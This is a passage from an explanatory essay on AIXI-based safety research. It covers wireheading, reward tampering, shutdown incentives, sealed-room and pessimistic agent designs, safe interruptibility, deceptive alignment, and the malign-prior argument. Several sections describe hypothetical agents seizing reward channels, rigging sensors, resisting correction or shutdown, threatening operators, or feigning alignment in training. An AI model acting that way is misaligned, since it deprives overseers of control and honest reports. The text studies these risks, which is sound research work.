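In another game, a robot and its partner earn 2 each if they cooperate. The robot can earn 3 and leave its partner with nothing, but only after a long calculation that heats up its computer. If the partner feels any heat, it refuses to cooperate and each gets 1. The robot's best plan is to cooperate without thinking hard. AIXItl can't do this, because it tries a vast number of programs at every step. Real computers also give off heat and use electricity, so the side effects of computation could matter for them too.

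### Choosing as part of the world

Giving the agent a complete description of itself isn't enough. *Embedded Agency* shows why with an agent that knows its own source code and can take either $5 or $10. The agent searches for proofs about what it would get from each choice. Suppose it finds a proof that it gets $5 if it takes the $5 and nothing if it takes the $10. It then takes the $5. Because it doesn't take the $10, the statement "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true in logic, where a false condition implies anything.

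Löb's theorem makes this seemingly circular reasoning work. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement. The agent can prove this about the statement on the $5 and the $10, so with enough time it finds the bad proof and takes the smaller note, and more time to think doesn't help. AIXI avoids the problem because it never predicts its own choice from a description of itself.

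Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, avoided it differently. They first moved the agent's code and memory into the environment, where other things can alter them, while an outside computer still ran the code. They then let the environment run the code as well. The value of such an agent is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ{πₜ} ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

Here πₜ is the agent's program at step t, ρ is the probability that the world turns the earlier programs into this one, u scores the history so far, and γₜ is the discount. Unlike AIXI's equation, this one has no max over actions. Once the agent is running, the world determines everything that happens to it, so the programmers choose only the first program. The best agent is the starting program with the highest value among those up to a fixed length. It may or may not reason about itself, depending on which works better.

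They gave an example in the Game of Life. The agent is a square of cells with a pattern inside called its heart, and it scores 1 for each step the heart survives. Gliders from outside can destroy the heart, so a good starting pattern has to avoid them. This agent is mortal and has only the computing power its world provides, but finding the best starting pattern still takes unlimited computation.

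Orseau and Ring offered a definition but no learning theorem, and they admitted that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", where ρ is the universe we live in. Hibbard objected that their framework gives no way to compute ρ, because it makes no assumptions about what the agent observes, and concluded that it is no basis for a solution. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the framework seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

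### Reflective oracles

Another repair is to enlarge AIXI's set of hypotheses to include agents like AIXI. Making the agents computable wouldn't be enough, because two agents simulating each other would each have to simulate the other's simulation of itself, without end.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) proposed a device, called an oracle, that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. A program can query the oracle about whether the probability that some program will print a given symbol is above a number p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

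The random answers prevent a paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to print A or B, and then print whichever the oracle calls less likely. Any fixed answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers each way half the time, the program prints each letter half the time, so neither is more likely and the oracle has made no mistake. If a program might run forever without printing anything, the oracle divides the probability of that happening among the symbols.

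*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) used such oracles to solve an old problem in game theory. It constructed a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best replies to reasonable beliefs about which strategies in the set the other players will use. Each player can therefore give some probability to what the others really do. In a known game that repeats forever, players who reason this way come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. If players don't know the game, or even that other players exist, but use Thompson sampling, the probability that they play nearly the best reply still approaches 1.

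The proofs assume that all the agents consult the same oracle, though many different oracles are possible. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people, but they speculate that it might fit members of one culture or the parts of a single mind. *Embedded Agency* objects that the agents still need unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs.

A reflective version of AIXI can represent another agent of its own kind under an anvil, but this is different from learning that its own computer can break. When it plans, it still assumes it will choose the best action at every later step, so the oracle alone doesn't remove the assumption behind the anvil problem.

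### Agents that predict their own actions

Self-AIXI drops that assumption. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues gave the agent a mixture of possible policies for itself as well as a mixture of possible environments. The agent predicts its own later behavior and chooses the action that looks best given that prediction.

Suppose action A leads to a task that gives a reward of 1 if the agent works and 0 if it idles, and action B gives 0.6 whatever the agent does. AIXI assumes that it will work, so it chooses A. If Self-AIXI gives itself only a 50% chance of working, it values A at 0.5 and chooses B. When it does take on such tasks, it works, and its prediction of itself improves. But if it always chooses B, it may never learn that it would work.

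Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's if two assumptions hold. Its real policy must be among those it considers, and its behaviour must be "sensible off-policy", a technical condition on how much value it loses after actions it wouldn't normally take. Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a set of policies that meets the first assumption, but they noted that nobody had shown the second to hold for any choice of policies and environments. Kim and Lee made Self-AIXI take a random action at a small fixed rate, and proved without these assumptions that it eventually performs within a chosen margin of the best, but random actions are a doubtful remedy where one of them could destroy the agent.

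In Catt and colleagues' experiments, a practical approximation of Self-AIXI beat one of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two others.

Self-AIXI can consider the policy "after an anvil hits the box, do nothing useful". But its beliefs about itself are independent of its beliefs about the world, so learning physics doesn't make this policy any more probable. Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI removes this separation by using a single Solomonoff predictor for the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so one physical law could explain both.

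Wyeth and Hutter point out that researchers usually assumed, without proof, that this simple idea would fail. They tested it on a very easy world, in which the reward equals the agent's action, either 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never settles on predicting that the reward will match the action, whereas ordinary AIXI learns to predict this world whatever actions it takes.

Joint AIXI differs in that it also gives hypotheses more weight for predicting actions. Suppose one hypothesis predicts every reward with certainty but treats the actions as coin tosses. Another predicts the actions with certainty but gives each correct reward a probability of only 0.9. After ten steps, the weight of the second relative to the first has grown by a factor of about 350, although the second is worse at predicting rewards. If a program generates the actions, a hypothesis that predicts both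 actions and rewards correctly eventually outweighs those that don't. The failure therefore requires a sequence of actions that no program could generate. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence.

They also proved a more hopeful result. If the predictor's probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, as Solomonoff preferred, it learns any world without randomness, whatever the actions. The proof covers only worlds whose percepts never stop, so it doesn't show that the agent could learn about its own death. They think the result is unlikely to extend to worlds with randomness, but the question is open.

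### Universes that include the agent

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, take joint prediction further. Their agent's hypotheses are whole universes that contain the agent, its way of learning, and any other agents. They use reflective oracles to prove that the true universe can be among these hypotheses even when it contains other agents of the same kind. The agents then learn to predict one another, and each comes close to the policy that is best according to its own beliefs.

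Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two agents get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. If an agent expects its partner to make the same choice with probability c, it expects 2c points from cooperating and 3 − 2c from defecting. Cooperating is better if c is above 75%, so two identical copies cooperate. A classical agent, which takes its partner's choice as fixed, defects.

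The preference for short programs encourages this reasoning. Describing two unrelated agents of 1,000 bits each takes about 2,000 bits, but describing an agent and its copy takes little more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under their universal prior an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. They present this as a new route to cooperation, but it may help people less than it helps machines, because copies of one AI resemble each other far more than they resemble people.

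These agents also have unlimited computation. The theory can now describe an agent that treats itself as part of its universe, but not yet one that must choose what to think about because its computation is limited.

### Harmless, reckless or uninformative

If AIXI can't learn that its computer matters, it has no reason to defend the computer. In the discussion of Soares's post, one participant argued that AIXItl "wouldn't pay a penny" to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting its code. It might therefore ignore an off switch that affects only the computer. It would have even less reason to resist a temporary pause, since no time step would pass without a reward. But if the switch also cut power to the arms or the reward cable, AIXI could foresee that loss and try to prevent it.

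Bensinger concluded that dualistic agents aren't plausible as either Unfriendly or Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's terms for superintelligence that is bad or good for people. He thought they couldn't improve themselves well enough to become superintelligent. He still didn't consider AIXI safe, because he expected it to seize its reward button and "neutralize any agents" that might interfere.

Orseau and Ring drew the opposite lesson from the same blind spot, warning that an agent unaware that something could alter its computer or memory "may tend toward highly risky behaviors". For example, a machine that doesn't expect a fire in its server room to affect it has one less reason to prevent the fire, which would also harm people in the building.

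Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI mainly as a contrast to show what a theory of embedded agents still lacks. Soares called AIXI a useful model that leaves out self-modification, which he considered essential to any intelligence explosion. Wyeth and Hutter think researchers have neglected the most direct ways of modifying AIXI and should study them before abandoning it.

The hope that dualism makes such machines harmless is the weakest of these conclusions. People who build expensive robots will want them to protect their own hardware, and will train or design them to do so. Bensinger added that if AIXI itself built computable machines to work in the world, it would soon learn not to make them dualistic. A reward-seeker that understands what its computer does also has more reason to protect that computer, as Ring and Orseau found when they let the world rewrite their agent's program. The theorems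 about the repaired agents concern how well they predict, how much reward they earn and how they play against one another, and none settles whether such an agent would let someone switch it off.

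## Can an AIXI-like agent be made safe by changing its design?

The theory's developers have also tried to remove the danger by changing the agent's design. They have altered its goal, the value it puts on survival, how far its influence reaches, how it treats uncertainty and how it learns from interruptions. They have proved theorems about the altered agents, but much of the dispute is about whether a real machine could meet the theorems' assumptions.

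### A goal the agent has to learn

The most direct change is to replace the sum of rewards with a different function. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) lets AIXI maximise almost any function of its history of actions and percepts, provided that events in the distant future make less and less difference. Without that condition there may be no best policy, because an agent might always gain by waiting one more step, like Hutter's immortal worker who never takes a holiday. Designers still have to write the function, and because it can depend only on actions and percepts, the agent can still fake its inputs.

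In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed that the agent infer its goal from reward instead of maximising reward. The agent starts with a list of goals its designers might have had in mind, each with a probability, and treats reward as evidence about which is right.

That isn't enough on its own. In their example, a chess-playing agent gives probability 2/3 to a goal under which a loss is worth −1, and 1/3 to a goal under which a loss is worth 1. An undecided game is worth 0 under both. The agent can also rig its sensor to always read 1. If it does this and loses on purpose, it concludes from the reading that losing was the goal, and by that goal it has scored 1. Everitt and Hutter proved that an agent like this values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

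Everitt and Hutter therefore let the agent take an action only if two of its predictions will agree afterwards: the reward it expects to read, and the reward it expects the true goal to give. After a loss, based on its list of goals, the agent expects a true reward of −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, but a rigged sensor is certain to read 1. These predictions disagree, so the rule forbids rigging the sensor and losing. With an unrigged sensor, a loss is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the undecided game. Everitt and Hutter proved that under this rule an agent gains nothing by manipulating its evidence. In a small simulation, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state where its sensor read the maximum. The restricted agent usually had only states with unrigged sensors to choose from.

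The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and it assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is honest. In the simulation, Everitt and Hutter arranged this by calibrating the agent on two states they knew to be honest, but they left open how to do it in general. The rule would forbid useful actions if the predictions disagreed in honest states, and it would allow tampering in any dishonest state where they agreed.

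### Rewards that may be wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau, Hutter and Legg, treated tampering as one case of a wider problem, in which the reward an agent observes differs from the true one. In a boat-racing game, for example, a program scored well by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but it lost every race. A household robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

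No agent can handle incorrect rewards without some assumption about which ones are wrong. The robot could suspect the reward for showering, but it could just as well trust that reward and suspect the one for baking cakes. For every world that fits its observations, there is another that fits equally well and has the opposite true rewards. Everitt and colleagues proved that, without such an assumption, any agent's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

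They then assumed that only a few places give false rewards, and that the agent can go anywhere and stay there. An agent that uses reward only as evidence of the true reward can still do almost as badly as possible. It settles on the reading that seems the best evidence of true reward, and that reading may come from a place that gives false rewards.

The agent does better if it can learn about a place without being there. For example, someone in the kitchen could tell the robot that standing in the shower is worthless. If at most q places distort the agent's evidence, the agent can settle any question by a majority vote of reports from more than 2q places. With one distorting place, three reports from different places are enough. A report from a single place known to be reliable also suffices. Stories and careful human evaluations in a laboratory can supply such reports. Watching a supervisor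 at work is less dependable because it mostly reveals the value of nearby options.

This result assumes a fixed set of corrupt places. Everitt and colleagues left open what happens if the agent's own actions can spread the corruption, as with Ring and Orseau's delusion box. An agent that could interfere with most of its sources would defeat the majority vote.

Where cross-checking is impossible, they suggested optimising less hard, an idea they took from Jessica Taylor, who worked on it at MIRI. The agent lists the places where it has seen a reward above some threshold, picks one at random and stays there. Suppose there are 1,000 places with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, one of them false. With a threshold of 0.968, about 32 places qualify. The agent has at most a 1 in 32 chance of picking the false one, so its expected true reward is at least 0.968 × 31/32, or about 0.94, whereas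 an agent that always chose the highest observed reward might pick the false one and get nothing.

In an experiment on a small grid, four good squares were worth 0.9 each, and a false square showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. A standard learning program earned an average true reward of about 0.01. The randomising agent averaged 0.77 with a threshold of 0.8, but only 0.05 when there was one good square. The method therefore needs good options to outnumber false ones. It also assumes that a false option is worthless, not disastrous. A 3% chance of choosing one may be acceptable if the result is wasted effort, but not if the agent seizes its reward channel and defends it.

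In later work on reward tampering, Everitt, Hutter and others considered an agent that judges every plan by its current reward function, even if the plan would change that function. Such an agent gains nothing by rewriting the function to give itself the maximum reward. But depending on the details, it may resist people who want to correct the function, and it might still feed the function false inputs.

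### What ending is worth

Other designs change how much the agent has to lose. The probabilities in AIXI's prior add up to less than 1 because some programs stop printing. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpreted the missing probability as the probability of death, after which the agent perceives and does nothing. They proved that the agent acts exactly as if death brought a reward of 0 at every later step.

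Suppose an agent knows its world and can either run for ten more steps at a reward of 0.5 each or end immediately. Continuing is worth 5 and ending is worth 0, so it continues. If its builders subtract 1 from every reward, continuing is worth −5 and ending is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to end. Subtracting a constant from every reward usually doesn't change an agent's choices. It does here because the 0 for ending comes from the missing probability, which the subtraction doesn't affect.

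Martin and colleagues tentatively suggested using this as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They admitted that such an agent would itself be dangerous and would need a safe way to end. It would have a reason to attack people if that were the quickest way to get them to switch it off. It would also be hard to make an agent indifferent to shutdown by adjusting its rewards. Subtracting exactly 0.5 makes both choices worth 0 in the example, but an agent that then found a way to earn slightly more would choose to continue.

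An agent that learns from experience can come to underestimate its risk of death. Suppose it starts out giving equal probability to a safe world and to one with a 1% risk of death at each step. After surviving 500 steps, it considers the dangerous world about 150 times less likely than the safe one, even if the danger is real, because the only evidence for the danger would have been its own death. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI becomes certain it will survive its actual course of action, though it may still believe that something it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

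Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability means death. They know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide, and a program that stops printing may just have failed as a predictor. They propose treating the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next, and valuing it by the worst rewards that could follow. If rewards range from 0 to 1, subtracting 1 from each makes the worst possible total over ten steps −10 instead of 0.

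| | Continue for ten steps | End, if missing probability means death | End, if it means ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Every reward reduced by 1 | −5 | 0 | −10 |

If missing probability means ignorance, the agent prefers to continue in both cases and the tripwire fails. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. But whether the agent prefers to continue or to end depends on which rule its builders choose, and it would never learn from experience that they chose the wrong one.

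### A sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter kept reward as the goal but limited what could affect it. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, the agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types in replies and rewards. The agent tries to maximize only the rewards in the current episode, which ends before the door opens. If the operator leaves early, the remaining steps get a reward of 0. The agent might persuade the operator to do something outside, but by then the episode's rewards would be settled, so the agent has no use for power in the outside world.

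In some episodes, a human mentor chooses all the actions. This is more likely when the agent expects to learn a lot from the mentor. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of calling on the mentor falls to zero. They expect the agent to do far better than the mentor. For example, with enough data about cancer, it might propose research that the mentor couldn't have thought of.

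They also found a gap in the argument, similar to the camera model in the magic box example. The agent might believe that its reward is whatever the computer's memory holds, not the number the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later alters the memory. They therefore changed the prior to penalise explanations that use a lot of memory to predict events within an episode. If each extra memory cell halves an explanation's weight, 30 extra cells reduce it to about a billionth of what it was. They proved that, with a severe enough penalty, the agent will very probably end up planning as if its actions couldn't affect its current rewards through the outside world.

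The proof assumes that keeping track of the outside world during an episode takes more memory than keeping track of the room alone. The paper's evidence for this, that the better programs on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments, is weak. If the assumption is false, the agent may have the usual reasons to seek power. The theorem also does not cover the early period. The paper expects the agent to learn that an open door means no more reward before it knows enough to make elaborate plans outside, but calls this reasoning "hand-waving".

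The operator is another weak point. The agent might threaten the operator with harm to the outside world unless it gets a high reward. They reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could prevent the harm by doing nothing after leaving. The agent also has a reason to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct. They consider this manageable, because people who discover a bad answer can ask in the next episode for the best argument against the new answer. This works for mistakes that people notice in time, but a drug with a hidden flaw could do great harm before anyone finds the flaw, even if the agent didn't intend any.

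### Caution about anything new

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, described an agent that can act outside a sealed room but avoids causing anything that has never happened before. It considers only enough of its most probable explanations of the world to cover a chosen share of its belief, such as 95%. It judges each policy by whichever of these explanations has that policy doing worst.

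Suppose an agent has three explanations, with probabilities of 60%, 37% and 3%. A familiar action earns 0.6 under all of them. A new action earns 0.9 under the 60% explanation, 0.8 under the 37% explanation and 0 under the 3% explanation. If the agent has to cover 95% of its belief, it can ignore the 3% explanation. The new action's worst result is then 0.8, so the agent takes it. If the agent has to cover 98%, it must include the 3% explanation. The new action's worst result is then 0, so the agent keeps to the familiar action.

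The agent can also ask a mentor to choose, and it is more likely to ask when it thinks the mentor could earn much more than the agent cautiously estimates it would earn itself. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that the chance that it asks falls to zero. Their safety theorem covers any event that a program can recognise within certain limits of time and memory. If the event has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause it unless the mentor chooses the action. This holds even if nobody has described the event to the agent or thought of it beforehand.

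The proof gets its protection from the threat of "hell", the same defect in AIXI's prior that Leike and Hutter used to keep AIXI stuck on a bad policy. For each event, some explanation describes a world that matches the true one until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. No observation before the event can count against this explanation, so an agent that takes it seriously has a reason to avoid the event.

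The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If the protective explanation has a prior probability of one in a million, the theorem guarantees 99% safety only if the agent covers 99.999999% of its belief. A long initial period under the mentor's control could reduce this requirement by first teaching the agent about the true world.

Pessimism might also prevent reward tampering. An agent unsure whether its reward depends on the signal or on its operators' satisfaction would judge a plan to seize the signal by the worse of the two possible results, and so wouldn't try it. Cohen and Hutter argue this only informally.

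The theorems assume that the true world is among the agent's explanations. People must also be able to trust the mentor, because once the mentor causes a certain kind of accident, that accident has a precedent and the theorem no longer rules out a repetition. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing a new kind of disaster might also avoid producing the first cure for a disease, since that would be unprecedented too. Cohen and Hutter still expect the agent to outperform people, and so to be more useful than a machine that only imitates them, because people often miss patterns they could be 99% certain of from their own observations. They proved this kind of improvement only in a simple case, where a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, and the agent comes to choose the better action more than half the time.

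### Learning from interruptions

In 2016, Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a paper on safely interruptible agents, which aimed to keep an agent from learning to avoid interruption. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for fetching a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting one inside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone carries the robot in from outside before it earns anything. Fetching boxes therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner still wants the boxes fetched. A more capable robot might learn to disable its stop button.

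Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's policy, and required the agent to learn to act as if no more interruptions would come. Their robot would then value fetching at 1 and keep going outside. Some common learning algorithms already have this property, because they estimate the value of the best next action rather than the next action actually taken. Others need only a small change. Orseau and Armstrong also showed that an idealised agent could have the property in any computable world without randomness.

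An agent like this doesn't learn to resist its stop button, but it has no reason to preserve the button either, and it might build another machine without one. It also doesn't prepare for interruptions, which could be dangerous if someone stopped it while it was carrying boiling water. The results concern what an agent learns over many temporary interruptions, so they give less assurance about a capable agent that foresees a single permanent shutdown.

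### Objections and replies

Risk-focused researchers can accept all these theorems and still object that the theorems assume what is hardest to build. *Unbounded analysis* warned that researchers can simplify away the part of a problem they don't understand. For example, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter assume that nobody has tampered with the computer that runs their agent, although people fear that a capable reward-seeker would tamper with it.

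The developers reply that theory has to come first, as Hutter does with his comparison to chess. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter want a safe design to be available when general intelligence becomes practical. Cohen and Hutter expect better shortcuts for Bayesian reasoning to make their agent more practical too. But a shortcut could remove what makes the agent safe. The pessimistic agent avoids a disaster because one of its countless explanations predicts it, and a practical program that considered only 20 explanations might leave that one out.

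Competition is a separate problem. A company can't run a factory with an agent that works only in a sealed room, and a pessimistic agent passes up opportunities that a less cautious one would take. Cohen and Hutter guarantee that their agent will eventually do as well as its mentor, but buyers will compare it with other machines. Cohen expects some builders to be careless, and he wants governments to prohibit dangerous agents. Safe designs could make a prohibition easier to sustain, because people would lose less by obeying it.

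MIRI's newer argument about training implies that a neural network might act like a pessimist throughout its training and still have some other goal. The theorems don't apply to that network, because they assume that the agent's rule for choosing actions is known. A developer could answer that engineers should train only the predictions and write the decision rule themselves. Everitt and Hutter's restriction would suit such a machine, since it uses only the machine's probabilities and doesn't require understanding how the network represents the world. Safety would then depend on whether those probabilities were accurate in situations that never arose during training.

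## Is a machine that only predicts or imitates people safe?

A more drastic remedy is to give the machine nothing to maximise and have it predict what a person would do next, then do that. Suppose an office assistant can raise money by phoning clients, emailing them or robbing a bank's computers. It predicts that the person it copies would phone 70% of the time, email 29.999% and rob the bank 0.001%. If robbery brings in the most money, a reward maximiser robs the bank every time. An imitator takes each action as often as it expects the person to, so it robs the bank once in 100,000 tries on average.

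Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. A machine that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely bad imitation of a person. The claim covers only extinction, and an accurate imitator of a fraudster would still commit fraud. The argument is also weaker if someone has already put the machine in charge of everything, because no person has been in that position and so there is no behaviour to copy.

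The article answers six arguments for the opposite view. In most of them, a process inside the imitator has its own goal and takes control of the output.

### Goals inside an imitator

David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) argues that because people plan, a flexible model that learns to imitate their decisions should come to approximate the process behind them, including the planning. In Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument, an imitator that favours simple explanations might settle on "achieve X as well as possible" rather than "achieve X as a person would", because the former is a simpler idea. The surest way to achieve X may be to take over the world first.

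They reply that the data rule this out, because nobody in the data ever pursued anything that way. Suppose the program for perfect planning is 100 bits shorter than the human-like one, so it starts out 2^100 times as likely, but it gives each recorded action only half the probability that the human-like one does. After 100 recorded actions the two programs are equally likely, and after 200 the perfect planner is 2^100 times less likely. This is a good answer to the worry about a perfect planner, but a weaker one to Krueger's own starting point, because a human-like planner with a slightly different goal could fit the data almost as well.

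Cohen and Hutter restate a 2008 argument by Yudkowsky that a very good predictor sometimes has to choose what to think about. On this argument, whatever makes those choices has accurate prediction as its goal, and could serve that goal best by first taking control of humanity. Cohen and Hutter answer that it would have no reason to think it could take control. Its choices have only ever affected a calculation that ends when the prediction is output, and a model in which they also affect the Earth would need extra parts that no observation supports.

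This is consistent with their earlier argument about the camera and the magic box, because the agent there acted in the world and looked far ahead, while the chooser succeeds or fails within a single calculation. The reply would be weaker for a chooser that aimed for accuracy over many predictions and could influence later data, since it might gain by making people more predictable.

In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a machine able to simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must contain that ability somewhere. In the restated argument, this part then finds that controlling people serves its ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine takes in a goal and a list of possible actions and returns a plan, which something else has to carry out. If an imitator works out how a person would use email to get computers manufactured, it stores numbers in its memory but sends no email. This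 shows that the ability alone doesn't lead to a takeover, but Yudkowsky's premise remains plausible, and further training could attach a goal to the ability.

Another argument comes from a 2022 story by the writer Gwern Branwen, who considered the scenario plausible enough to discuss but not likely. In the story, a text predictor starts treating its own recent output as the opening of a tale about a superintelligent AI, and continues it. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author who writes that a character takes over the world doesn't know how to do it, and neither would a faithful imitation of that author. This holds for one author at human speed. A million copies running a thousand times faster might find a plan that no author could, so the reply also depends on how people use the imitator.

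In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors described a problem they called deceptive alignment. When a neural network learns to imitate a person, training repeatedly adjusts its numbers so that it gives more probability to what the person did. The network might come to contain a part that has its own goal and understands this process. That part would predict well during training to avoid being changed, then pursue its goal afterwards. Hubinger and his co-authors claimed only that this might happen, and their examples, as Cohen and Hutter point out, involve agents trained on reward.

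They also make two objections to the argument itself. First, the inner part need not model a world that continues after the next adjustment, because it never observes its choices affecting one. Second, its only useful act during training is to approve the output of whatever part imitates people, which takes no intelligence. They expect training to reuse its parameters for something more useful. Similarly, a network that has learned to recognise both pictures and music gradually loses its ability to recognise music if its training continues with pictures alone.

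They call this "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on how the network is built. The objection about beliefs is also open to doubt for a network trained on human writing, since some of that writing describes how people train networks. This reply depends more than the other five on what training does in practice, which only experiments can show.

### Programs with inhabitants

Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Reflective Oracles*, published the remaining argument in 2016. It does not depend on a flaw in training, because it concerns ideal prediction by Solomonoff's method.

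1. A short program keeps its full weight however long it runs, even if it simulates a whole universe for billions of years.
2. Intelligent life evolves in some of these universes.
3. The inhabitants work out their physics, see that a short program describes it, and realise that predictors elsewhere give that program weight.
4. They simulate other universes and look for places where someone relies on such a predictor. They then copy the data that the predictor has received so far into a spot from which a program could read its output.
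5. The program "simulate this universe and read that spot" now fits the data, so the predictor takes it seriously.
6. At an important moment, the inhabitants put something else in that spot, and the predictor repeats it.

If the predictor imitates a person, the last step produces an action no person would take, such as building an AI that serves the inhabitants.

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that the shortest program that makes a given prediction might work by simulating another universe, whose inhabitants have aims of their own. It compares this to writing programs in an awkward version of the programming language Python, which ignores any letter not typed ten times in a row unless it is inside quotation marks. One command runs quoted text as normal Python, so the shortest way to write almost any program is to type out that command and put normal Python in the quotes.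 This bypasses any safety feature the awkward language has.

The argument depends on how long such a program would be. Xu uses the Game of Life as an example of simple physics. Its rules take about 6 bytes in a suitable language. A starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might take 8 more, and an instruction to read one cell at intervals might take 2. The total is 16 bytes, and Xu allows a range of 10 to 1,000. He guesses that the data behind an important decision would contain at least a million bytes of information, far more than the program.

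But 16 bytes are 128 bits, and 128 extra bits divide a program's weight by about 10^38. The outcome depends on whether the inhabitants' program is longer or shorter than a plain one, which simulates our universe and reads the data from the right place. Xu argues that the inhabitants have an advantage because they can ignore every universe that doesn't use a version of the universal prior favourable to them, which leaves perhaps one universe in a million or a billion. They can also ignore unimportant decisions, which leaves perhaps one decision in a thousand. Together, these guesses give them an advantage of 30 to 40 bits.

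Suppose the advantage is 40 bits, and the inhabitants' program needs 30 bits more than the plain program. The inhabitants' program is then 2^10, or about 1,000, times as likely as the plain one, and the inhabitants control the prediction almost completely. If their program needs 50 extra bits instead, it is about 1,000 times less likely than the plain one and has almost no influence. The two cases differ by 20 bits, or two and a half bytes, while Xu's range for the inhabitants' universe alone is 990 bytes wide.

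Cohen and Hutter's main reply is that the inhabitants must have some rule for choosing which data to copy, and a program could apply that rule without simulating anyone. That program would have the same advantage but contain nobody who could deceive us. They add that if the version with inhabitants were simpler, we ought to believe that a demon is feeding us our experiences.

Xu answered a similar objection by arguing that nobody has to write the deception into the program, because intelligent inhabitants would think of it themselves. A program that encoded the deception directly would have to define what makes a decision important. But the inhabitants would have to want to deceive, even though it takes a lot of resources and they could never find out whether it had worked. Cohen and Hutter doubt that intelligence alone would lead them to do it.

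Cohen had raised another difficulty in his *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021). The inhabitants can't tell which part of their universe the program reads as its output, because nothing in their world depends on it. One small example has 3^80 possible output rules, or about 10^38, and intelligence doesn't help anyone guess the right one. Christiano replied in the comments that they don't have to guess, because they can send the same message in many ways at once, for example through star-sized clumps of matter or a quadrillion cameras. Few output rules would pick up any of these, but he expects that even fewer would pick up one ordinary camera on Earth. He is right that the plain program also needs a rule that finds its camera. Neither of them could calculate what share of the rules would work in each case, and the exchange didn't settle the matter.

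Wyeth, one of the theory's younger developers, came closer to Christiano's view in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). He had thought that if an ideal predictor gives weight to being in a simulation, people should too, so the predictor isn't making a mistake. He now thinks it is making one, because of its dualism. Solomonoff's method doesn't take into account that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts, so it treats data from a robot's camera as no more likely in advance than data from the inside of a star. An explanation in which someone deliberately chose a decision-maker's data accounts for why the data come from a decision-maker, and so gains probability that it shouldn't have. Wyeth still lists many obstacles. The other universe must be simple, produce life fairly early and have enormous computing power, and its inhabitants must care about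 universes they can never visit. He guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign" in practice.

Solomonoff's convergence theorem is only partly reassuring. It bounds the total error that the inhabitants can cause, since each false prediction lowers their program's weight, but it doesn't bound the harm from one error at a critical moment.

For real machines, computing time is a bigger obstacle. A participant in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* objected that the inhabitants would have to understand the predictor with less computing power than the predictor itself uses. Another replied that such gaps are common, because some algorithms are far more efficient than others at the same task. Even if so, a neural network that does a limited amount of calculation for each word does too little to simulate a universe in which life evolves. The argument is a serious problem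 for the claim that Solomonoff's method is an ideal to copy, but it is much weaker evidence about present-day imitators.

### An imitator that asks for help

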